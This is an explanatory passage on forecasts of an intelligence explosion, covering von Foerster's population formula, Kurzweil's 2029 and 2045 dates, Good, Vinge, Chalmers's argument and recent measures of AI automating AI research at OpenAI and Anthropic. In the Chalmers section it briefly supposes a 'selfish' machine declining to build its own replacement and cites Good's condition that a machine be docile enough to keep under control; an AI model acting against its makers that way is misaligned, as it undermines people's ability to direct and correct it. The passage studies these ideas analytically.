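| 2026 | 205 | 8.27 | 25 |

The paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death." Its formula gives 62 trillion people one day before its final date, each with about two square metres of land. On that final date, Friday 13 November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people, and the population grew by roughly 190,000, as on any other day that year.

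For more than thirty years the formula was fairly accurate, and if anything its figures were too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, put the real population still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. On the UN's current estimates, the curve overtook the real population at the very start of that year.

But the growth rate had fallen behind the formula about twenty years earlier. The formula implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.55% in 1963, about 1.9% in 1974 and 3.7% in 2000. The real rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, matched the formula in about 1974 and had fallen to 1.35% by 2000. Because population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, the total did not reveal the slowdown for two decades.

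The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the average number of children per woman fell from over 5 in the 1960s to 2.3, and that the UN now expects the population to peak in 2084 at just under 10.3 billion. Von Foerster and his co-authors were right that technology would keep pace with the number of people to feed, but wrong to assume that people who could support more children would go on having them. They could not have seen this error from their 24 estimates, because the assumption had held well enough throughout the period the estimates covered.

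A reader in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, saw the weak point in von Foerster's prediction at once. In November 1960 she wrote to him that overpopulation would soon come under control if women could have only the children they wanted, and he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. The historian MacEachern (2026) found her letter in von Foerster's papers and discusses it in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*.

It is hard to say how seriously he meant the forecast. He had trained as a magician, defended the paper against its critics with a straight face, and never wrote about population again. The forecast was also conditional on population growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. The paper recommended cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the global birth rate is now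 roughly half what it was in 1960, which is close to what the paper recommended.

### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's method rests on his *law of accelerating returns*, which holds that evolution, and later technology, uses the results of one stage to produce the next, so progress grows at least exponentially. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off, at which point the pressure to find a replacement rises. In computing, electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and Kurzweil draws one smooth curve through all five. He expected chips to reach the limits of miniaturization by about 2020 and something else, most likely circuits made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

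Kurzweil gets a date by comparing this curve with the human brain. *The Singularity Is Near* estimates that imitating the brain's functions takes 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010, and $1,000 to buy the same computing power by around 2020. He also expected better brain scanning to give researchers a working model of the brain by the mid-2020s. Together, the hardware and the model would let a computer pass the Turing test by 2029. A computer passes if judges who question it and some humans by text cannot reliably tell which is the machine. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass by 2029, under rules that give each of three judges two hours with every candidate.

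Kurzweil sets the singularity at 2045. He does not use the term for 2029, when he expects a machine to reach the human level, or for the early 2030s, when he expects the computing power that people add each year to match that of all living human brains. By 2045, $1,000 should buy 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as ten billion brains. If the world spends a trillion dollars on computing that year, it will buy a billion times that amount. The machine intelligence created in that year would then be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today, and people who had merged with it would share in the gain. Kurzweil calls this a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability".

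Setting the threshold at a billion is a judgement about what counts as profound, and the curve itself does not change in 2045. Going from 10^16 calculations per second in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045 takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months. At that pace, a threshold of a million would bring the singularity forward by seven and a half years.

By the same arithmetic, some large mistakes would move Kurzweil's dates by only a few years. Nvidia's top consumer graphics card of 2020, the RTX 3090, cost $1,499 and did about 36 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations per second. Per $1,000, that is about 1/400 of what he had predicted, though the gap is several times smaller at the lower precision that AI programs often use. At one doubling every nine months, a 400-fold shortfall means a delay of only six or seven years. A mistake about the pace matters much more. If each doubling took two years,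 the 33 doublings would last until about 2086.

Kurzweil's expectation for 2029 looks much less eccentric now than it did in 2005, but if it comes true, it will be only partly for the reasons he gave. Today's leading AI systems learned from enormous quantities of text and other data, and their developers did not need a detailed working model of the brain. The neuroscientist David Linden objected early on that Kurzweil confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it. Data might grow exponentially, Linden argued, while understanding grew only linearly. He may have been right about brain science, but slow progress there may not affect the date much.

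### The knee and the milestones

An exponential curve has no "knee", the point at which Kurzweil says nearly flat growth shoots up. If something starts at 1 and doubles every year, a graph of the first 10 years reaches 1,024 and seems to turn upwards around year 7, when the value is 128, an eighth of the full height. A graph of 20 years reaches 1,048,576, so 128 is far too small to see and the bend appears around year 17. On a graph of 30 years, it appears around year 27. The bend is always about three doublings from the right-hand edge, so its position depends on where the graph ends. On a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line with no bend.

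People at any point on an exponential curve can feel that they are living at its knee, so the feeling doesn't show that the present is special. To show that, they would need evidence that the doubling time is changing.

Kurzweil's best-known chart lists milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and plots how long ago each one happened against how long it was until the next. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line. The biologist P. Z. Myers complained that many of the events were chosen arbitrarily. People know more about recent history and divide it more finely, so a list might give the telephone and the computer separate entries but cover hundreds of millions of years of evolution with one. Kurzweil answered with a chart based on 15 lists compiled by other people, and again found a straight line. This answers the suspicion that he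 picked events to suit himself, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about recent history, because all 15 lists come from modern people with the same view of the past.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raised a more damaging objection in a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil's chart measures time backwards from the present. If the gap to the next milestone is always a fixed fraction of the time before the present, the milestones pile up at the present, no matter when someone draws the chart. A Victorian whose list ended with the railway and the telegraph could have drawn a similar line and concluded that the singularity was imminent. Von Foerster's doubling times also shrink in proportion to the time left, but he estimated the end date from his data. Kurzweil assumed one by measuring back from the present, so his chart cannot support 2045 or any other year.

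Other critics doubt that the curve will continue at all. The physicist Paul Davies wrote that exponential growth "never lasts", usually because something runs out. Anyone who extended the curve of space travel from the 1969 moon landing would have expected large lunar bases long before now. Theodore Modis, another physicist, thinks a logistic function, or S-curve, fits real growth better. By his estimate, a quantity that has reached what looks like the knee of the curve can grow only about another hundredfold.

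Kurzweil replies that he expected the trend to continue across a series of technologies, not within any one of them. This has held for computing since punched cards. But the series continues only if somebody finds the next technology in time, which can't be predicted from the curve. World population growth had also followed a curve for about two thousand years by 1960, before slowing in the decades that followed.

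### Good's deadline and Vinge's window

I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge both predicted when a machine or other being more intelligent than people would arrive, which is a different milestone from Kurzweil's billionfold expansion. Good's deadline, the end of the twentieth century, passed without an ultraintelligent machine. He had claimed only better than even odds, so the miss counts little against his forecast.

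Vinge predicted that the singularity would happen between 2005 and 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, and a fixed range doesn't move later as time passes. The range has four years left, and if Sam Altman is right that the singularity has begun, it began within that range.

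Most of the uncertainty about the date came from not knowing how much computing the brain does. Vinge reports a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). A minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap closes in about 15 years, in 2007, and the larger in about 50, in 2042.

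Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complicated design work. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and would probably remember the period as a golden age. Few singularity forecasts include such a test. Vinge's forecast passed, since computing power kept growing well past the early 2000s, but this supports his assumption about hardware more than his conclusion about minds.

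### From a date to a distribution

Shendruk compiled about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world and observes that today's most prominent warnings usually come as risks and probabilities rather than dates. In October 2026, a month before von Foerster's predicted doomsday, Li and colleagues did something similar for the singularity.

The starting point is the equation for fully automated AI research, with the illustrative values that Chan and colleagues use. At the initial growth rate, software quality would double in 4.5 months. Because growth speeds up, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, and quality becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The earlier figure of 19 months uses the same values but assumes a slightly slower start, in which the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months.

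Li and colleagues then divide progress into separate ideas, each of which multiplies software quality by a fixed factor. The wait for the next idea is random, but it gets shorter on average as quality rises. If r is above 1, the singularity is still certain in this model, but its date is now random, and how much it varies depends on how much each idea improves the software.

| Effect of each idea on software quality | Average time to the singularity | Range that leaves out the earliest 5% and the latest 5% | Chance within a year |
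|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost nil |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If the singularity depends on many small ideas, good and bad luck in finding them average out, but if it depends on a few large ones, a single long wait can delay it, and a few short waits at the start can bring the date much closer.

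One might expect the forecast to become sharper as the date approaches. In months it does, but relative to the time left it never improves. If each idea doubles software quality, the standard deviation of the remaining time is about 37% of its average at the start, and it is still 37% when the average has fallen to a week. After every idea the process is a faster copy of what it was before, with the same odds. (Von Foerster's rulers were in a comparable position. Charlemagne's error of 300 years and Elizabeth's of 110 are both about a quarter of the time they had left, though that uncertainty came from poor data.)

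The current doubling time is therefore more useful than a calendar date for anyone who has to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to put in place and should have a 95% chance of being ready in time. With doubling-sized ideas, work on it has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the illustration, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so even work begun at the outset would be too late to meet that standard.

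All this assumes that r is known. One published estimate of r has a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, which includes values that produce no singularity. Li and colleagues choose a probability distribution that matches this interval, and it gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the simple model without random ideas has a median waiting time of 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average waiting time is infinite because values of r barely above 1 give extremely late dates and are not rare enough to ignore, so a forecaster can give a median date but not an expected one.

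Observers also might not be able to detect the acceleration early. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the starting pace, sees every idea arrive and must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each idea adds 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months. If each idea doubles quality, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two. Real observers have a harder task because they see papers and product releases instead of a clean list of ideas, though they may also have information that the model leaves out.

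Policy can change the date too. If people permanently moved half of the automated researchers to other work, such as safety, the singularity in the simple model would still happen, but after about 44 months instead of 16.65. For growth to be exponential instead, the diverted share would have to keep rising, reaching 47% when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

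Li and colleagues do not offer any of these numbers as a forecast of AI development. The size of an idea has no direct, measurable counterpart, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and data. Its results about the form of the uncertainty are more useful than its figures in months.

### Which milestone a forecast dates

Much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from the choice of milestone. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job, so the wording probably accounts for much of the 69-year gap. The 2022 survey had put the two dates at 2060 and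 2164. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and they are better evidence of how unstable such dates are than of what researchers expect today.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dated a narrower milestone in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, by March 2027 AI can match the best programmers at the leading AI companies while working faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows within about a year. The first date is early, but the rapid move to superintelligence is the bolder prediction because it requires AI systems to speed up the research that produces their successors.

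## The argument from machines that design machines

The argument that AI systems would build ever better successors is more than sixty years old. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the cost, and one with that of the baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

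His better-known version of 1965 does without the lizard and the baby. As numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
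5. The same reasoning applies to that better machine, to the one it designs, and so on.

Good went almost directly from the second step to the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps between. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they quote him, but Müller (2020) keeps it in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

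The fourth step has two weaknesses. Good compares the machine with any one person, but large teams build AI systems. A machine could be a better designer than any one of its makers but worse than all of them working together. Developers could probably close that gap by running many copies of the machine, so the gap would delay the explosion more than prevent it. A better designer also need not produce a better design. A chess grandmaster can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child already plays as well as the game allows. Similarly, if people had already come close to the best possible machine, an ultraintelligent designer would only reach that limit sooner.

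The fifth step covers machines that people did not design, so it depends on the general claim that a more intelligent machine is also a better designer of machines, by enough to keep the process going. A teacher in the audience at Berkeley parodied this reasoning, as Chalmers recalls in his 2012 reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers. A superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. But nobody knows how to turn ordinary teacher training into a way of producing superteachers, and a teacher who is 10% better may not turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form cannot establish Good's conclusion without facts about designing machines.

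### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers divided the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which part was wrong:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be AI far more intelligent than any person.
4. There will therefore be superintelligence before too long.

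In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries, "soon" means within decades, and human-level AI means AI at least as intelligent as an average person. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, on very few planets, and only those planets would have anyone to draw conclusions from it. Chalmers accepted that this and other doubts made the argument from evolution secondary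 to the one from simulation. The premise that human-level AI will be built is now the least disputed of the three. Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence.

Progress beyond human-level AI depends on whether the method that produces it is *extendible*, meaning that developers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is only more like the original brain. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer. It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were already at or near the maximum, as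 a critic could argue. Good noted in 1962 that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, a limit that does not apply to machines.

The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. Chalmers calls the first machine that surpasses its makers AI₁, and the size of its lead δ. Every later machine (AI₂, AI₃ and so on) has to surpass its own maker by at least δ. This depends on his *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine must be able to build one 10% more intelligent than itself.

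Chalmers sorts the things that could block an explosion into three groups:

- *Structural obstacles*: no ability feeds on itself for long, because human intelligence is near an upper limit, because people cannot take the first step, or because the gains shrink.
- *Correlation obstacles*: some ability does feed on itself, but the abilities that people care about do not rise with it.
- *Manifestation obstacles*: people or machines could take the next step but don't, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of will.

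In 2010 Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will. People might ban the research, or a machine might decline to build its own replacement. Good had foreseen a "selfish" machine of this kind and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers doubted that a ban could last indefinitely. When he raised the idea with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they generally agreed that the government would not stop such AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

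### How shrinking gains add up

Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows rounded results for five patterns of gains, on a scale where people score 100 and the first machine scores 110.

| Gains in points | 10th machine | 100th machine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … (half the last gain) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
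| 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 … (nine-tenths of the last gain) | 165 | 200 | 200 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … (10 divided by the machine's number) | 129 | 152 | None |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 … (constant) | 200 | 1,100 | None |
| 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 … (10% of the current level) | 259 | 1.4 million | None |

If each gain is a fixed fraction q of the one before, the gains add up to the first gain divided by 1 − q. If the first gain is 10, the total is 20 for q = 0.5, 100 for q = 0.9 and 1,000 for q = 0.99. Such a series always has a ceiling, though it may be far above the human level. There is no ceiling if the gains are constant, and there can be none even if they shrink, as in the third row, though the level then rises very slowly.

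Intelligence could grow without limit even if the proportionality thesis is false, so refuting the thesis does not show that there is a ceiling. Suppose people are at 100 and each generation of machines gains 10 points. The first machine, at 110, is 10% better than people, but the machine it can build, at 120, is only 9% better than the one people could build. The thesis fails at this first step, yet the level still eventually passes any limit.

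The thesis does not have to hold forever. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a human, a multiple Chalmers gives as an example of superintelligence.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott called Chalmers's proof unsound, because gains that keep shrinking exponentially add up to a finite total. Chalmers answered that he had defined δ as a minimum gain, which excludes such a series. He is right about the proof, but McDermott's doubt then applies to the premise that each machine can achieve that minimum. Chalmers agrees that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on this premise, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

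### Whether each step is harder than the last

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis holds through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also shifts from intelligence to design ability, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet unable to design a computer. If the thesis is about design ability alone, the example still fails, because Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything. These objections leave the thesis with little support, though they do not show that it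 is false.

One of Thorstad's own reasons to expect slower growth is that research often gets harder as it proceeds, much as fishing a pond gets harder once the easy fish have been caught. US regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and Moore's law held only because the industry put vastly more money and labour into it. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so handing them to AI would not remove it.

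Ideas do seem to get harder to find, but most models of an intelligence explosion already assume this. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because research effort grew fast enough to make up for falling productivity. If AI does the research, each improvement adds to the supply of effort. The dispute is then about whether effort grows faster than difficulty, which in the growth equations means whether the returns to research effort are above 1. Yudkowsky similarly treats the explosion as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", in which a mind uses its abilities to improve itself.

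Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The largest number of transistors on a chip grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The transistor comparison is evidence against equating intelligence with hardware. The performance evidence is weaker, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them, such as Elo ratings for chess programs.

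### Slow experiments and the surroundings of a mind

Even if ideas came easily, one slow part could limit the speed of the whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its running time on work that engineers can't speed up, it will never run more than ten times as fast, however much they speed up the rest. Thorstad applies this reasoning to the whole loop of self-improvement, which also depends on mines, chip factories and power stations.

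Experiments may also slow progress. An editor of the book that contained Good's 1962 article added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to solve them. The editor's example was psychical research, but medicine offers a better one. A trial of whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes five years, however clever the people or machines that planned it. AI research is delayed less because most of its experiments run on computers. Such delays slow progress but don't limit how good the machines eventually become.

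Some critics doubt that intelligence can be separated from its surroundings. In their commentaries on Chalmers, Francis Heylighen stressed the body and Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers replied that developers could give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural environment along with its brain. This is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot reach or pass the human level, particularly within centuries. It gives less support to anyone who expects an explosion within months, because a machine that has to learn from bodies and institutions in the real world can learn only as fast as they allow. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas take a related view in a *Science* paper. According to Meyer, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, they think people may already be inside the next intelligence explosion without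 having noticed.

### One quantity or many

A scale on which people score 100 assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Müller notes that Kurzweil and Bostrom both seem to assume this, though neither discusses intelligence at length in his books. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this view *intelligence realism*, which holds that intelligence is one universal capacity, measurable in every system. *Intelligence pluralism* holds that it consists of many capacities that depend on context and can't be reduced to a single measure. Realists can point out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a general factor called g. But this correlation among humans need not hold among machines.

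*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defends a pluralist view, in which a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. To turn this into a score, someone has to list the types of task, weight them and combine the results. One scoring method might rate a system at 3.56, while an equally plausible method would rate it very differently. The problem is severe for AI, which can beat people at some tasks and make errors at others that few people would make. If there is no fair way to rank such systems, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially.

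Thorstad mentions one measure of intelligence that advocates could adopt, proposed by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. This makes the idea more precise, but the result still depends on which tasks the tester includes.

Chalmers anticipated the objection with a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence, so nobody has to rank whole minds. It needs an ability G that can be used to create systems with more of it, such as programming, and an ability H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, which rises if G rises far enough. Suppose that people can write a program 1.2 times as good at programming as they are. If a better programmer can produce a proportionately better programmer, this program can write one that is at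 least 1.44 times as good as people, the next is at least 1.73 times as good, and so on, until G is high enough for H to rise as well.

This version of the argument survives the pluralist objection, but its conclusion is narrower. An explosion in programming ability might bring rapid advances in science without improving wisdom or the ability to make peace. Chalmers leaves open which abilities would rise together. He adds that the link can be indirect, since a very good designer need not be happy but might be able to design happy systems.

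Uneven abilities could also slow the loop, because people would have to do any part of AI research that machines still did badly, and that part would hold back the rest. For a pluralist, progress on the particular abilities that AI research uses would therefore be the best evidence of an explosion, and much more informative than a general test score.

### Three conclusions of different strength

Good's argument can support several conclusions, and they do not all depend on the same premises.

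| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Machines surpass people | People can build human-level AI, and the method is extendible. |
| Progress accelerates | AI does enough of the research for each improvement to speed up the next, by more than rising difficulty and slow steps hold it back. |
| Progress runs away | The acceleration continues through many generations, with no nearby ceiling or fixed delay, and nobody stops it. |

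Machines could surpass people without ever designing a machine, because human engineers could extend the method. Diminishing returns do not rule this out. Even in the series where each gain is half the last, the machines end up 20% more intelligent than the people who built the first one. Far greater intelligence takes more steps, but the steps need not speed up. If each machine took five years and was 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase would take 245 years, which roughly fits Chalmers's "within centuries". He gives "within decades" for the last stage. If that means thirty years, a new machine would have to arrive about every seven months. Chalmers argues that the later steps would be quick because the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains.

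Acceleration does not need superhuman intelligence. Human-level AI could speed up research by running faster than people or in more copies, provided that no slow step holds up the work. In reply to McDermott, Chalmers imagined a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years with hundreds of geniuses. Even if its way of thinking were close to the best possible, it would be many levels beyond any person.

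Runaway progress needs much more, as Bostrom's case for it in *Superintelligence* shows. In his model, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort, weighted by quality, divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets a singularity by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling a machine's intelligence halves the effort needed for each further unit. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times as high after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

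Bostrom bases the fall in recalcitrance on the history of computing, where he assumes that roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since doubling hardware capacity eventually took 18 times as much research as it had at first. With that correction, recalcitrance rises, and Bostrom's model does not produce even exponential growth in intelligence. This removes Bostrom's historical evidence, but AI software may not follow the same pattern as chips, so its recalcitrance has to be measured separately.

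## Whether automated AI research is speeding itself up

The best evidence on whether AI software gets harder to improve comes from the companies that now use AI to improve it. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research act as extra staff, and the larger staff builds better systems, which enlarge the staff again. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Some of the authors work at the companies they assess, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

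Leading AI companies could run far more AI researchers than the thousands of human ones they employ. AI models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that none of the capacity goes to customers.

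Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Better chips, for example, ran better software for designing chips. But AI might take over more of the work, and as its share rises, each improvement speeds up more of the research that leads to the next one.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. The table gives the report's estimates for each. "Room to grow" is the factor by which each loop could multiply effective computing power, a measure that counts better software as if it were more hardware.

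| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and ways of training and running models | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^13 |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to print a large stock of new chips | 65% alone, 75% with software | A further 10^6 |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running the factories | Years to build a factory | 80% alone, 90% with the other two | A further 10^5 |

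Progress accelerates, in this sense, if each advance of a given size takes less time than the one before. The percentages are judgements from March 2025. They assume that AI has fully automated the loop and that human factors such as regulation or war don't interfere.

The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve the design even slightly, doubling the input more than doubles the output. That isn't guaranteed in software research, but AI will probably automate software research first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own researchers doing it. Much of the knowledge of chip-making passes from master to apprentice at other companies, where AI developers have no data to train on. If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion, one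 could still come later and more gradually through hardware.

In recent years, a jump in ability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power. At that rate, the software loop's entire gain, a factor of 10^13, would produce only about four such jumps.

### How much of the research AI already does

Measurements so far cover only the software loop. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for an AI system that works on a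 task by itself. Before June, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

None of these figures measures how fast research advances. AI might write 80% of the code in a project where most of the time goes to waiting for results. An agent-workday measures how long a program ran, and in eight hours an agent might do a month of human work or only repeat the same mistake. Li and colleagues therefore refuse to treat OpenAI's ratio as an estimate of research labour. The 26% figure comes closer, but automating that share would have a modest effect by itself. If those tasks had taken up 26% of people's time and now took none, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

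In OpenAI's data on individual tasks, agents succeeded more often at several levels of difficulty between January and July 2026. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

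Chan and colleagues add examples of AI systems succeeding and failing at research. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one research problem in AI safety, and in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. An automated pipeline came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than for the main programme. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

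### From more labour to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, so the increase in total output is well below eightfold, but every standard economic model he tried showed that output had more than doubled. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code has not become wordier. This is doubtful, because people have less reason to keep code short when a machine writes it. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

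Asking people directly gives similar numbers. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked, and their speed by a factor of 3. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people's impressions of how much AI helps them differ from the measured effect.

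More productive researchers also don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, since progress depends on computing power as well as labour. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace through productivity alone would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) calls that far too pessimistic and guesses that labour about five times as fast would be enough. It says the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies a figure of around eight. If employees really had become four times as productive, that would be nearly enough to double the pace of progress by Redwood's estimate, whereas Anthropic's would still require a gain about ten times as large.

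### METR's investigation at Anthropic

One way to get around this disagreement is to measure the pace of progress itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about 2.5 people working full-time. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

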